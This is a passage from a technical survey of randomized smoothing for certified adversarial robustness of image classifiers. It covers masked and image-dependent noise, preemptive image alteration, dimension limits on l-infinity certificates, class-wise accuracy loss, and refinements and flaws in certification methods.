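Two properties make the theory useful for a defence with several steps. First, processing an output cannot make the inputs easier to tell apart, so the mask network and the classifier can be as complicated as the defender likes. Second, two looks with values μ₁ and μ₂ together count as one look with

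μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂²)

even if the second look depends on the outcome of the first. Dividing by ‖δ‖ and squaring gives the rule for the combined noise level, 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂². A defender with a budget of σ = 0.5 who takes the first look at σ₁ = 1.0, for example, has σ₂ = 0.58 left for the second.

Making the second look depend on the first requires no extra noise. Two looks planned in advance with the same noise levels, averaged with the best weights, would also be equivalent to one look at noise level σ.

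Masking can reduce the noise needed when the adversary has an l-infinity limit. If the adversary can change every value by up to c, the l2 norm of the change is at most c√d on the full image but only c‖w‖ on the masked one. A mask that keeps a quarter of the values and sets the rest to zero halves this bound, so the second look needs only half as much noise for the same guarantee, and the visible part of the image is clearer. An adversary with an l2 limit could put the whole perturbation into the visible part, so masking would not reduce the noise needed.

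The certified l-infinity radius is σ/(2√d) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where σ is the combined noise level. The mask can enlarge this radius only by raising pA or lowering pB, and the result is still divided by √d. On CIFAR-10, an l2 radius of 0.5 corresponds to an l-infinity radius of 0.009, or about two steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

Lyu's group built a benchmark that places CIFAR-10 images on backgrounds of different sizes. The mask raised standard accuracy on it by up to 15 percentage points over ordinary smoothing. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the task was to recognise features that occupy a small part of the picture, and the largest gain was 7.7 points. The smallest gain across the two benchmarks was 1 point.

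Both benchmarks are well suited to masking because most of each image is irrelevant to the answer. On ImageNet, certified accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points and standard accuracy stayed about the same. ImageNet objects often fill much of the image, and the background can help identify them, so a mask has less to remove.

### Noise shaped by the image

Hong and Hong (2022), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing*, keep the whole image and change the noise. A small network, the noise generator, takes the image and outputs a mean and a standard deviation σᵢ for the noise at each pixel. They train it together with the classifier. The smallest σᵢ sets the certified l2 radius, as always when noise differs between pixels. The mean affects the radius only through the vote shares, and it can move an image near the decision boundary towards the centre of its class.

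Hong and Hong report that certified accuracy improved by up to 32.9% on CIFAR-10 and 20.6% on ImageNet. The largest radius at which they could certify 20% of the images rose from 1.10 to 2.96 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.92 to 3.73 on ImageNet.

The theorem requires the noise to have the same mean and standard deviations at x and at x + δ. The noise generator breaks this condition because it takes the received image as input.

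An extreme case shows how misleading the reported radius can be. Suppose the generator recognises the class of a clean photograph and uses a pattern for that class as the mean of the noise, such as one pattern for cats and another for dogs. Suppose too that the pattern remains visible through the noise and that the base classifier looks only at the pattern. Nearly all the votes will then agree, and the formula will give almost the largest possible radius for every photograph that the generator recognises. But the generator is an ordinary network that reads the image without noise. An adversary who fools it with a tiny perturbation changes the pattern and therefore the votes.

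A trained generator won't necessarily go this far, but training pushes it in this direction because the loss falls whenever the classifier labels the noisy copies correctly. Nobody has measured how much of the reported gain comes from this effect.

The accounting of Lyu's group allows a repair in which the generator would read a separate noisy copy, with noise level σ₁, instead of the received image. The mean would then use no extra budget, because the generator would compute it from an output already counted. The standard deviations could vary freely above a fixed minimum, σ_min, and the combined noise level σ would follow from 1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ_min². With both levels at 1.0, σ is 0.71, so the radius would shrink by 29% even if the votes stayed the same. The votes would probably also become less unanimous, since the generator would have to recognise the image through noise.

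## Certification experiments: altering the image before the adversary receives it

The defences described so far process an image that an adversary may already have changed. If the image's owner alters it slightly first, this can make the smoothed classifier's votes more one-sided, which enlarges the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 56% to 78% without changing the classifier. The method depends on the adversary never obtaining the original image. If the owner and the adversary are allowed to change the image by the same amount, the gain has a fixed upper limit.

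### Finding a nearby image that is harder to attack

In *Preemptive Image Robustification for Protecting Users against Man-in-the-Middle Adversarial Attacks*, Moon, An and Song (2022) consider a person who uploads photographs to a social media site that tags them automatically. An adversary intercepts the upload and perturbs the photographs so that the site mislabels them. To prevent this, the user alters each photograph by a distance of at most d, uploads the altered version and discards the original. The adversary can then add a perturbation of size at most r. In every experiment, d equals r.

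Let x be the original, x′ the altered image, x″ the attacked image and c(x) the class that the classifier gives the original. The user solves a problem with two levels:

minimise over x′ the maximum over x″ of ℓ(x″, c(x)), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d and ‖x″ − x′‖ ≤ r

The loss ℓ is again the cross-entropy. The inner maximum is the adversary's best attack on x′, and the outer minimum is the image on which that attack does the least damage. The algorithm repeats three steps 100 times:

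1. Attack the current x′ with 20 steps of projected gradient descent to find x″.
2. Compute how the loss at x″ depends on x′, and move x′ in the direction that lowers it.
3. If x′ is now more than d from the original, bring it back within that distance.

Computing the exact gradient in the second step would require differentiating through all 20 steps of the attack. Under the l2 norm, each attack step divides by the length of the loss gradient, which shrinks as the image becomes safer, so the exact gradient can become extremely large. Moon and colleagues leave out the terms that cause this.

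The user does not have to know the true class, because the algorithm protects whichever class the classifier predicts for the original image. If that prediction is wrong, the alteration makes the mistake harder to reverse. The user also needs the classifier's gradients, so the site would have to share its model or build the alteration into its own app.

The only change for a smoothed classifier is that the search uses the base classifier's average class probabilities over five noisy copies of the image, because the majority vote has no useful gradient. Certification then proceeds as usual on the altered image, with 100,000 votes, and is valid regardless of how well the search went.

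### Certified and empirical results

Moon and colleagues used base classifiers trained on noisy images, including the ImageNet networks of Cohen and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | Original | 82.84% | 55.58% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25, radius 0.5 | Altered | 84.72% | 77.95% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, radius 3.0 | Original | 47.02% | 12.68% |
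| ImageNet, σ = 1.0, radius 3.0 | Altered | 52.66% | 27.89% |

The alterations are small. A distance of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 or 3.0 on ImageNet, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about two steps on the 0–255 scale. The rise in standard accuracy probably comes from images on which the procedure had abstained because the correct class led but lacked a clear majority.

On ImageNet, the 27.9% at radius 3.0 is close to the 29% that the best denoiser-based stack certified on unaltered images, although the 27.9% comes from only a 2019 ResNet-50. But the two figures measure different things, because the 27.9% is for images that the owner has already moved by up to 3.0 before the adversary starts.

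The same researchers also attacked smoothed classifiers directly, using projected gradient descent with ten restarts. They tested one adversary who did not know about the alteration and attacked the uploaded image, and another who knew the algorithm and tried to attack the original image without having seen it.

| Dataset | Images | Standard accuracy | Unaware adversary | Aware adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
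| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1, size 0.5 | Original | 92.14% | 53.01% | 53.01% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1, size 0.5 | Altered | 92.35% | 89.98% | 80.71% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25, size 3.0 | Original | 69.93% | 8.61% | 8.61% |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25, size 3.0 | Altered | 70.05% | 57.24% | 67.72% |

Knowing about the alteration helped the adversary on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet. Even in the worse case for each dataset, accuracy was 28 percentage points higher on CIFAR-10 and 49 points higher on ImageNet than without the alteration.

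The noise levels in these experiments are too low for the accuracies to indicate what a certificate could deliver. With 100,000 votes, σ = 0.1 can certify a radius of at most 0.38 and σ = 0.25 at most 0.95, while the attacks used distances of 0.5 and 3.0 respectively. A guarantee at those distances requires the heavier noise of the certified experiments, which lowers standard accuracy.

### What the certificate covers

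The certificate covers every perturbation of the altered image up to the certified radius, but it does not cover every image within distance r of the original. Such an image can be as far as d + r from the altered one. In the CIFAR-10 experiment that distance is 1.0, while the certificate reaches 0.5. A better alteration could not close this gap, because the classifier stays the same and still misclassifies any image near the original that it misclassified before. An adversary who has kept a copy of the original can attack it as if the user had done nothing. This is why the user must discard the original, and why the aware adversary in the experiment had to guess where it was.

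The method also gives no protection if the adversary alters the image first, because it then reinforces whatever the classifier predicts for the attacked image.

### A ceiling on the gain

How much could a perfect search achieve? Here the certified radius is the score σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the earlier proof, which changes by at most the distance the image moves. An alteration of size d can therefore raise the exact radius by at most d:

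R(x′) ≤ R(x) + d

If an image altered by at most d has a radius of at least r for the correct class, the original must have had a score of at least r − d for that class. The share of images certified at radius r after the alteration therefore cannot exceed the share certified at r − d before it. Cohen and colleagues reported certified accuracy on ImageNet, with σ = 1.0, of 12% at radius 3.0 and 19% at radius 2.0. An owner allowed to move those images by 1.0 could raise the 12% to about 19% at most.

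When the budgets are equal, r − d is zero, and a score of zero means that the correct class has half the votes. Certified accuracy on the altered images therefore cannot exceed the smoothed classifier's standard accuracy on the originals, apart from sampling error. This limit also follows from the definition of the certificate. The original lies within d of the altered image, so it is inside the certified ball or on its edge, and the classifier gives the same answer throughout that ball. If that answer is correct for the altered image, it is also correct for the original. This argument does not involve Gaussian noise, so it applies to any certification method and any norm.

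Moon and colleagues certified 77.95% of images on CIFAR-10, below the ceiling of 82.84%, and 27.89% on ImageNet, below the ceiling of 47.02%. Altering the images achieved 82% of the possible gain on CIFAR-10 but only 44% on ImageNet. The search may have been too weak under the heavier noise, or the remaining images may have had no suitable neighbour. An original image whose correct class has barely half the votes can reach radius r only if its score rises at the maximum rate along the whole path, as it would for a linear classifier.

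A more accurate smoothed classifier would raise the limit on certified accuracy. The ready-made diffusion stack of Carlini and colleagues had a standard accuracy of 60.0% on ImageNet at σ = 1.0 but a certified accuracy of only 13.1% at radius 3.0, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Altering an image for that stack with the same settings would take about 10,000 gradient computations through the diffusion model, an amount of computation at least comparable to certifying the image with 10,000 votes. Moon's group did not test a denoiser.

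### Certifying altered images without noise

Frosio and Kautz (2023), in *The Best Defense is a Good Offense*, certify altered images without sampling, so the certificates have no failure probability. They follow a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer, to obtain a lower bound on the score of the correct class and upper bounds on the others. If the lower bound exceeds every upper bound, no change within the range can alter the predicted class. The owner adjusts the image to improve the worst-case result.

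They call their method, A⁵, the first certified preemptive defence, and wrongly write that the earlier method of Moon's group provides no certification. The earlier paper reports certified accuracies for smoothed classifiers.

A⁵ comes in several versions. One optimises the alteration for each image separately, using the image's true class. Another trains a small network to produce the alteration without being given the true class, and a third trains that network and the classifier together. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 images certified against l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, using the best training setting for each entry.

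| Owner's l-infinity budget | True class known | Network, class unknown | Network and classifier trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 32.9% | 29.4% |
| 8/255 | 40.4% | 38.8% | 40.5% |
| 16/255 | 44.8% | 40.3% | 55.8% |
| 32/255 | 50.3% | 42.6% | 57.2% |

The first column is another check on the ceiling. The classifier was right on 46.0% of the originals. With equal budgets of 8/255, certified accuracy was lower, at 40.4%. It passed the ceiling only with an owner budget of 32/255, when the owner could change each value four times as much as the adversary. An owner with the larger budget can move a misclassified image far enough into the correct class to leave a margin.

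The version that uses the true class is useful mainly as a theoretical benchmark, as Frosio and Kautz acknowledge. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 15% to 75%, while the version that learns the alteration together with the classifier reached only 21%. The owner's budget was 16/255, while the classifier had been trained to withstand changes of 1/255. With such a large budget and access to the true class, the optimisation can add a pattern that identifies the class, and the researchers observed class-specific patterns.

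### Smoothing altered images for copy detection

*Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the newest work to combine alteration with randomized smoothing, and it concerns image matching. Online platforms recognise new uploads of known pictures using perceptual hashes, short codes that stay similar when an image changes slightly. An adversary tries to change a picture just enough to avoid a match. The method alters each picture before publication and stores the altered version as the reference. When someone uploads a picture, the system repeatedly adds noise to both the upload and the reference and compares their hashes. It then decides whether they match by majority vote over these comparisons.

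The comparison is a two-class base classifier that takes the pair of images as input. The adversary can change only the upload, so the pair moves the same distance as the upload, and the standard radius applies.

Across eight hashing systems, smoothing alone gave a mean certified radius of 0.252, and the alteration raised it to 0.299. The true gain may be larger, because no radius can exceed 0.2993 with σ = 0.10, 5,000 votes and α = 0.001. Seven of the eight systems had exactly that mean with the alteration, so every comparison must have returned a match for essentially every pair. The most informative result is for NeuralHash, the remaining system, whose mean rose from 0.169 to 0.299.

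A large radius is not enough to make a system useful. One of the seven systems had a large radius but also matched every pair of unrelated images in the test. A system that always reports a match is completely stable, but it cannot tell images apart. The other six rarely matched unrelated images, at a rate of about 6% for one and at most 0.3% for the rest.

The equal-budget ceiling does not apply here, because the owner may change each value by up to 16/255. On these 512 by 512 pixel images, that allows an l2 distance of up to 56, almost 190 times the certified radius. The change can be visible, especially as altered texture, and its size depends on the hashing system.

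### Faster alterations for unknown classifiers

A photographer rarely knows which classifier will process an image, and may not want to wait half a minute for each image to be altered. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2024) address both problems in *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense*, but their method provides no certificate. They compute the alteration on one publicly available robust network and test it on others. The first step moves the image towards a confident, correct classification. The second computes an attack and moves the image in the opposite direction. Each step averages the gradient over 20 noisy copies of the image, which makes the alteration less specific to the network used.

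On CIFAR-10, the new alteration took 0.02 seconds per image, compared with 34 seconds for the method of Moon's group. Under AutoAttack with l-infinity changes of up to 8/255, an unseen robust network had 74.0% accuracy on the original images, 82.2% with the older alteration and 86.3% with the new one. Accuracy was 73.7% with A⁵, which designs its alterations for one particular classifier, so they did not help this other network.

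*Efficient Preemptive Robustification with Image Sharpening* (Liang and Pun, 2026) applies an ordinary sharpening filter in a single pass over the image, without using a neural network. In one test, Liang and Pun computed attacks on a ResNet-50 and tried them on 17 other networks. Mild sharpening raised average accuracy under attack from 41.3% to 56.0% and lowered accuracy on clean images by only about half a point. Such transferred attacks are weaker than attacks computed on the target network.

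Altering the image does little to protect a classifier that has no robustness of its own. In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, it raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 0.4% on one ordinary network and from 2.5% to 4.0% on another. The owner has nowhere safe to move the image if changes in almost any direction can cause a misclassification.

The group also tested whether an adversary can remove the alteration. The adversary applies the defence again and subtracts the second change from the altered image, assuming it resembles the first. When the adversary knew the exact network and settings, this reduced accuracy under attack from 86.3% to 76.2%, only 2.2 points above the undefended figure. Accuracy with a two-step version of the older method fell from 80.5% to 73.6%, slightly below the undefended figure. When the adversary did not have the exact network, the reversal mostly distorted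 the image.

Wang's group consider it unrealistic for an adversary to have full knowledge, but the network they used was public, and they recommend a private one as safer. The aware adversary in the study by Moon's group had less success, partly because that study used a stricter rule and counted an attack only if the result lay within r of the true original. Wang's group measure the attack from the image the adversary starts with. An adversary who undoes an alteration of size d and then adds a perturbation of size r can end up d + r from the altered image, so a certificate of radius r around that image does not rule out this attack.

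## Proofs: what no combination can exceed

A transformation applied to each noisy copy is part of the base classifier, so any limit that holds for every base classifier also holds for every such combination. Denoisers, crops and repeated denoising runs make a good base classifier easier to obtain, but they don't make any new base classifiers possible. The limits are most severe when an adversary can change every pixel slightly. To certify changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on ImageNet with 100,000 votes, smoothing needs a noise level of at least 3.19. A certificate can exceed such limits only by using more information about the base classifier than its vote shares.

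### Why stacks inherit the limits

In a stack f(z) = h(t(z)), the classifier h receives only t(z), a transformed version of the noisy copy z of an image. The most accurate prediction from z is the most probable class given z, and a single network could in principle learn to make that prediction directly. The classifier h cannot be more accurate than this, because t(z) contains no information about the image that z lacks. The same is true if t uses random numbers, because they are independent of the image.

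A denoiser replaces detail that the noise destroyed with detail learned from the photographs in its training data, and a network trained on noisy images could learn the same regularities. Diffusion models raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 57% to 71% at radius 0.5, which shows how far earlier base classifiers were from the best possible one.

These limits apply to certificates that treat the whole stack as a black box. A defender who can prove a property of t may get a stronger certificate. For example, the projection replaces the factor 55.4 with 30.2 for l-infinity perturbations on CIFAR-10.

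### From l2 to l-infinity

An l2 radius R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√d, where d is the number of values in the image. An l2 radius of 0.5 therefore covers changes of up to 2.3/255 per value on CIFAR-10, where √d is 55.4. On ImageNet, where √d is 388, it covers only 0.33/255, which is less than one step in an 8-bit file.

The table shows the l2 radius needed for several l-infinity limits and the lowest noise level that could certify each radius if all 100,000 votes agreed.

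| Change allowed per value | l2 radius, CIFAR-10 | Lowest σ, CIFAR-10 | l2 radius, ImageNet | Lowest σ, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 1.52 | 0.40 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 3.04 | 0.80 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 | 12.2 | 3.19 |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 0.91 | 24.3 | 6.39 |

The best denoiser-based combinations certified about 55% of ImageNet images at radius 1.5 and 29% at radius 3.0. A radius of 1.5 allows every pixel value to change by roughly one step on the 0–255 scale, and a radius of 3.0 allows roughly two. Computer vision researchers mostly study changes of 8 or 16 steps.

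### Why other noise does little better

Dividing by √d may look like a crude step that a better proof could avoid, but for Gaussian noise it is exact in the worst case. Take a base classifier that adds up all the pixel values and returns class A if the total is below some threshold. An adversary who raises every value by c raises the total by cd. The noise gives the total a standard deviation of σ√d. Class A therefore loses its majority when

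cd = σ√d · Φ⁻¹(pA), or c = σΦ⁻¹(pA)/√d

which is R/√d. Changing the shape of the noise hardly helps as long as each value receives independent noise with the same standard deviation, because the sum of many independent values is close to bell-shaped anyway.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove a general result for a large class of independent, identically distributed noise. They use the lp norm, which is the pth root of the summed pth powers of the absolute changes. It equals the l2 norm at p = 2 and approaches the l-infinity norm as p grows. For p above 2, the largest certifiable radius shrinks at least as fast as

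1/d^(1/2 − 1/p)

At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the radius need not shrink as images get larger. For l-infinity the exponent is 1/2, as in the example.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) shows that correlating the noise between pixels does not avoid the limit if the noise has to work with every base classifier. This requirement means that, for a fixed perturbation size ε and gap δ, no perturbation up to size ε may change the smoothed answer whenever the leading class is ahead of the runner-up by more than δ in vote share.

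Their proof has three steps. First, if the guarantee holds for every base classifier, then shifting the noise by a permitted perturbation can change the probability of any event by at most δ. Otherwise some base classifier could exploit the difference. Second, this forces the noise to spread out along the direction of the shift, because no interval as long as the shift can contain more than a share δ of the probability. Third, there are many such directions. A vector with entries of +ε and −ε has an l-infinity norm of only ε but an l2 norm of up to ε√d, and at least d/2 vectors of this kind, some of them padded with zeros, lie at right angles to one another. The noise has to be spread out along all of them, and Pythagoras' theorem adds up the contributions. For noise η and an l-infinity adversary, the expected squared length satisfies

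E‖η‖² ≥ (ε²d²/800) · (1 − δ)/δ²

The average variance per pixel value therefore grows in proportion to d. Blum and colleagues prove the same growth rate for 99% of the individual values and conclude that Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d is almost optimal.

The constant 800 makes the bound weak for real images. With ε = 8/255 and δ = 0.8, it requires a standard deviation of only about 0.24 per value on ImageNet, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs 9.5 at the corresponding vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1. The paper does not try to optimise the constants, so the useful part is the growth rate. It also describes any suitable independent noise as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are much more common than under a Gaussian. This is overstated, because Gaussian noise with σ = 2ε√d/δ meets the paper's requirement.

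Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, consider what any method can certify from label statistics alone, that is, from how often the base classifier returns each class under noise. In high dimension, they show, such a method cannot achieve nontrivial certified accuracy against lp perturbations of the order of

min(1, d^(1/p − 1/2))

The upper bound scales as 1/√d for l-infinity and is constant for l2. It omits a constant factor, so it does not contradict the certified l2 radii of 3.0 on ImageNet.

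*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) extends the negative results to the l2 norm for a much wider family of noise distributions. For noise that is symmetric about the origin, it gives two upper bounds on the radius that scale as 1/√d. This fits the Gaussian case if the rate is relative to the total length of the noise. That length is about σ√d, so dividing it by √d gives about σ, and the Gaussian radius is proportional to σ.

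These theorems imply low accuracy only if larger images cannot tolerate more noise. That assumption fails for CIFAR-10 images enlarged sevenfold in width and height by repeating their pixels. Averaging the repeated pixels lets the classifier tolerate seven times the noise, so the certified l-infinity radius stays the same. Real photographs lie between this case and the one where larger images tolerate no more noise, because higher resolution adds both repetition and fine detail. Still, none of the ImageNet experiments described so far used a noise level above 2.0, and changes of 8/255 require 3.19.

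### The cost in accuracy

Heavier noise lowers standard accuracy. Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues give one reason in *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020). When a network trains on noisy images, the noisy copies of differently labelled images may overlap. Beyond a certain noise level, the network can no longer fit some labellings of the training images without error, although it could fit them without noise. The researchers also show that a classifier may be unable to learn a task perfectly after smoothing, even if it could before.

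On CIFAR-10, however, overlap between known images can explain little of the loss. Balls of radius 4 around the test images do not collide, so any two images are at least 8 apart. At σ = 1.0, the best possible test would mistake a noisy copy of one image for a noisy copy of another at distance 8 only 0.003% of the time. The difficulty lies in unseen images, where the classifier has to account for every photograph that could have produced the noisy copy. None of these theorems establishes how accurate a perfect base classifier would be on unseen images, so the best certified accuracies to date may be well below what smoothing allows.

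### Some classes lose more than others

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues show in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) that the loss of accuracy differs greatly between classes. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on noisy images and smoothed them at the same noise level. The table gives average accuracies for the worst and best classes, and the average certified radius (ACR).

| Noise level σ | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy | ACR |
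|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4% | 53.2% | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 0.32 |

Raising σ from 0.50 to 1.00 barely changes the average certified radius but halves the accuracy on the worst class. In one example at σ = 1.00, the smoothed classifier recognised 68% of ships and 22% of cats. The mean radius over correctly classified images alone rises with σ throughout, from 0.34 to 1.80, so reporting only this figure would hide the loss of accuracy on the worst class.

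Geometry explains part of the effect. Suppose the base classifier returns some class only inside a ball of radius R. Once the typical length of the noise exceeds R, most noisy copies of even the central image fall outside the ball, and the smoothed classifier cannot certify any image in that class. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that this happens at σ = R√(2/d) at the latest. All valid images fit in a ball of radius √d/2, so a class whose region lies within that ball has no certifiable images at σ = 0.708 or above, whatever the resolution. In high dimensions, the actual threshold is close to 0.5. Unbounded regions that fit inside a sufficiently narrow cone also shrink, by an amount proportional to σ.

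Stacks can avoid this particular limit because it assumes that each class occupies a bounded region. If software clips each noisy copy to the range from 0 to 1, every point that clips to a picture of a cat belongs to the cat region, however far away it is. A denoiser extends the regions in a similar way. Images from one class can still be misclassified as a similar class, since noisy cats may look more like dogs than noisy ships look like anything else.

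The imbalance between classes is extreme when the classifier has not been trained on noise. Mohapatra's group smoothed ordinary pretrained classifiers, and at σ = 0.50 more than three quarters of the classes on both datasets had 0% accuracy. One CIFAR-10 class reached 98%, which suggests that the network assigned nearly every noisy copy to that class.

Training on a larger number of noisy copies of each image helped only up to a point. At σ = 1.00, using 10 copies instead of one raised the worst class from 22% to 28% and the best from 73% to 74%. With 50 copies, the worst class fell to 3% and the best to 64%. The researchers recommend limiting the noise level and adapting the training noise to the geometry of the classes.

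### Learning more about the base classifier

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the dimension limits come from the usual certificate, not from smoothing itself. They use one noise distribution to smooth the classifier, which determines its predictions, and others only to probe the base classifier during certification. Adding more probing distributions therefore doesn't reduce accuracy, and each one rules out some of the worst-case classifiers that the standard proof allows.

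Ettedgui and colleagues' main example uses noise spread uniformly over a ball. In 3,072 dimensions, moving the ball by a tenth of its radius leaves an overlap of only about 0.6% with its old position. The standard certificate is computed only from the base classifier's answers inside the original ball, so it must count the other 99.4% of the moved ball as wrong, even for a classifier that is right everywhere. They prove that for sharply curved decision boundaries, the certificate's underestimate can approach the maximum possible as the dimension grows. Gaussian noise has no sharp edge, and its certified l2 radius does not vanish in this way.

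They also prove that, where the standard certificate for uniform noise is exact, the vote share must fall as the ball gets larger. When they enlarged the ball slightly on CIFAR-10, the vote share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. A better certificate could therefore give those images a larger radius, though the test does not measure how much larger.

With enough noise distributions, a certificate can come as close as desired to the smoothed classifier's true robustness. The proof divides the input space into a fine grid and probes each cell separately. On CIFAR-10, splitting the range of each of the 3,072 pixel values into just two parts would give 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵, cells. The number drops sharply if the defender already knows something about the shape of the decision boundary, but without such knowledge the method remains theoretical.

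Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, use one extra distribution. They measure the usual vote share and also the share of correct votes under a second kind of noise, typically restricted to short noise vectors. The worst-case classifier must match both figures. Earlier attempts used the gradient of the vote share instead of a second distribution. Li and colleagues say this brought marginal gains and required many samples.

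Suppose class A wins 60% of the votes on a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 1. The standard radius is 0.25. Now suppose a second sample of 100,000 votes, drawn only from the shorter half of the noise vectors, is unanimous for A. Almost all the votes against A must then come from the longer half. A small perturbation barely changes the share of long vectors, so votes against A cannot exceed half the total until the perturbation is about 1.2 long.

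With Gaussian noise this pattern is implausible. The lengths at σ = 1 are about 55.4, give or take 0.7, and no real network is likely to be perfect just below the middle of that range and wrong 80% of the time just above it. The main theorem therefore concerns a generalised Gaussian distribution whose vectors vary much more in length. If the base classifier makes no errors at all on sufficiently short noise vectors, and d is large enough, the certified l2 radius is at least

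0.02σ√d

The corresponding l-infinity radius is 0.02σ, or about 5/255 at σ = 1, and does not shrink with resolution. The l2 bound is 7.8σ on ImageNet, twice the maximum that 100,000 votes can certify by the standard formula, but only 1.1σ on CIFAR-10. No finite sample can rule out errors completely, so the theorem describes an ideal case, and practical certificates have to allow for a few undetected errors.

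Li's group report consistently larger radii than the standard formula gives on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and the handwritten-digit dataset MNIST, using 100,000 votes. The advantage grows with dimension when they use 200,000 to 800,000 votes. The method works with any base classifier, including one with a denoiser. Diffusion denoisers require a known noise strength, but the strength of generalised Gaussian noise varies from copy to copy. A stack could estimate the strength from each noisy copy without affecting the certificate.

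### Limiting how fast the scores change

The worst-case classifier in the standard proof switches abruptly from one class to another. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) excludes such jumps by assuming that the base classifier's score for a class, which lies between 0 and 1, changes by at most L per unit of distance. The score can then go from 0 to 1 only over a distance of at least 1/L. This assumption requires the system to average scores instead of counting votes, because a vote jumps from 0 to 1.

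To a good approximation, this has the same effect on the radius as replacing σ with

√(σ² + 1/(12L²))

without adding any noise to the images. Delattre and colleagues illustrate their theorem with L = 4 and σ = 0.12. An average score of 0.90 then gives a radius of about 0.18 instead of 0.15. At σ = 0.5 the gain is only about 1%, so the method helps least at the noise levels that large radii require.

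Proving a value for L is the harder problem. For a ResNet-110 trained on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, the researchers estimated a local value of about 25, but multiplying the bounds for the individual layers gives 3 × 10¹². Neither figure noticeably enlarges the radius. For LiResNet, an architecture designed to limit L, they estimated 4.8 and proved a bound of 6. With L = 6, a valid certificate would gain about 8% at σ = 0.12 and less than 1% at σ = 0.5. Placing a diffusion denoiser in front of the classifier would require a bound for the denoiser as well.

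Delattre and colleagues base their CIFAR-10 curves on the local estimates, which come from searching for steep directions and may miss the steepest. They present the curves as an approximation that helps explain why smoothed classifiers withstand attacks better than their certificates suggest. The certified benchmark figures therefore do not change.

A separate part of their work does produce valid certificates. Bounding the runner-up's vote share can enlarge the radius, but on ImageNet it normally means dividing the failure probability α among 1,000 classes. They use a first sample to group unlikely classes together, which leaves three to five groups. In their ImageNet experiment at σ = 0.5, this kept much of the one-class bound's advantage at small radii and much of the 1,000-class bound's advantage at large radii.

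### Discarding noisy copies

A system can also discard noisy copies that fall outside a chosen set, such as those on which the classifier is not confident, instead of repairing them. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that this can invalidate the certificate. If the system discards nine out of ten copies and 90% of the rest vote for class A, only 9% of all copies survive and vote for A. The standard proof applies to the 9%, not the 90%, because an adversary can change which copies survive.

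A one-dimensional example with σ = 1 shows the error. A filter keeps only noisy values below −1, which belong to the first class, and above 1, which belong to the second. For an input of −0.1, 57.6% of the noisy copies it keeps vote for the first class. The standard formula then gives a radius of 0.19, although the majority vote changes at 0, only 0.1 away.

The remedy is to count discarded copies in the total. In the example with 90% of the surviving votes, the leading class has 9% of all copies and the others have at most 1%, so the valid radius is

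(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(0.09) − Φ⁻¹(0.01)) ≈ 0.49σ

The incorrect calculation gives 1.28σ. For some filters, a proven bound on how widely the surviving copies spread gives a larger valid radius than counting does.

Filters that keep only the noisy samples inside a convex set, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, are an exception. Khilji and colleagues prove that the standard formula remains valid for the surviving votes. The set of valid images, with all values between 0 and 1, is convex, so a defender could draw every noisy value from a Gaussian restricted to that range. This would not make the images clearer, because at σ = 0.5 black and white pixels would average 0.36 and 0.64, so the contrast would fall by 72% and the noise by only half. Clipping out-of-range values to 0 or 1 also keeps the ordinary certificate, and it doesn't discard any samples.

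Khilji's group tested a published confidence filter on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, where it kept about half of the noisy copies. Applying the standard formula to the surviving votes gave an apparent certified accuracy of 60.1% at radius 0.5. The valid figure was 32.0%, below the 39.2% that the same network achieved without the filter. Searching 128 images, the researchers confirmed 12 cases in which the answer changed inside the radius that the incorrect calculation had reported. With a second filter, designed so that they could prove how widely the surviving copies spread, they certified 19% of 2,000 newer test images at radius 0.5, compared with 26% without filtering. When they compared nine confidence thresholds on development data, not filtering worked best.

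## Attack studies: how stacked and unstacked defences hold up

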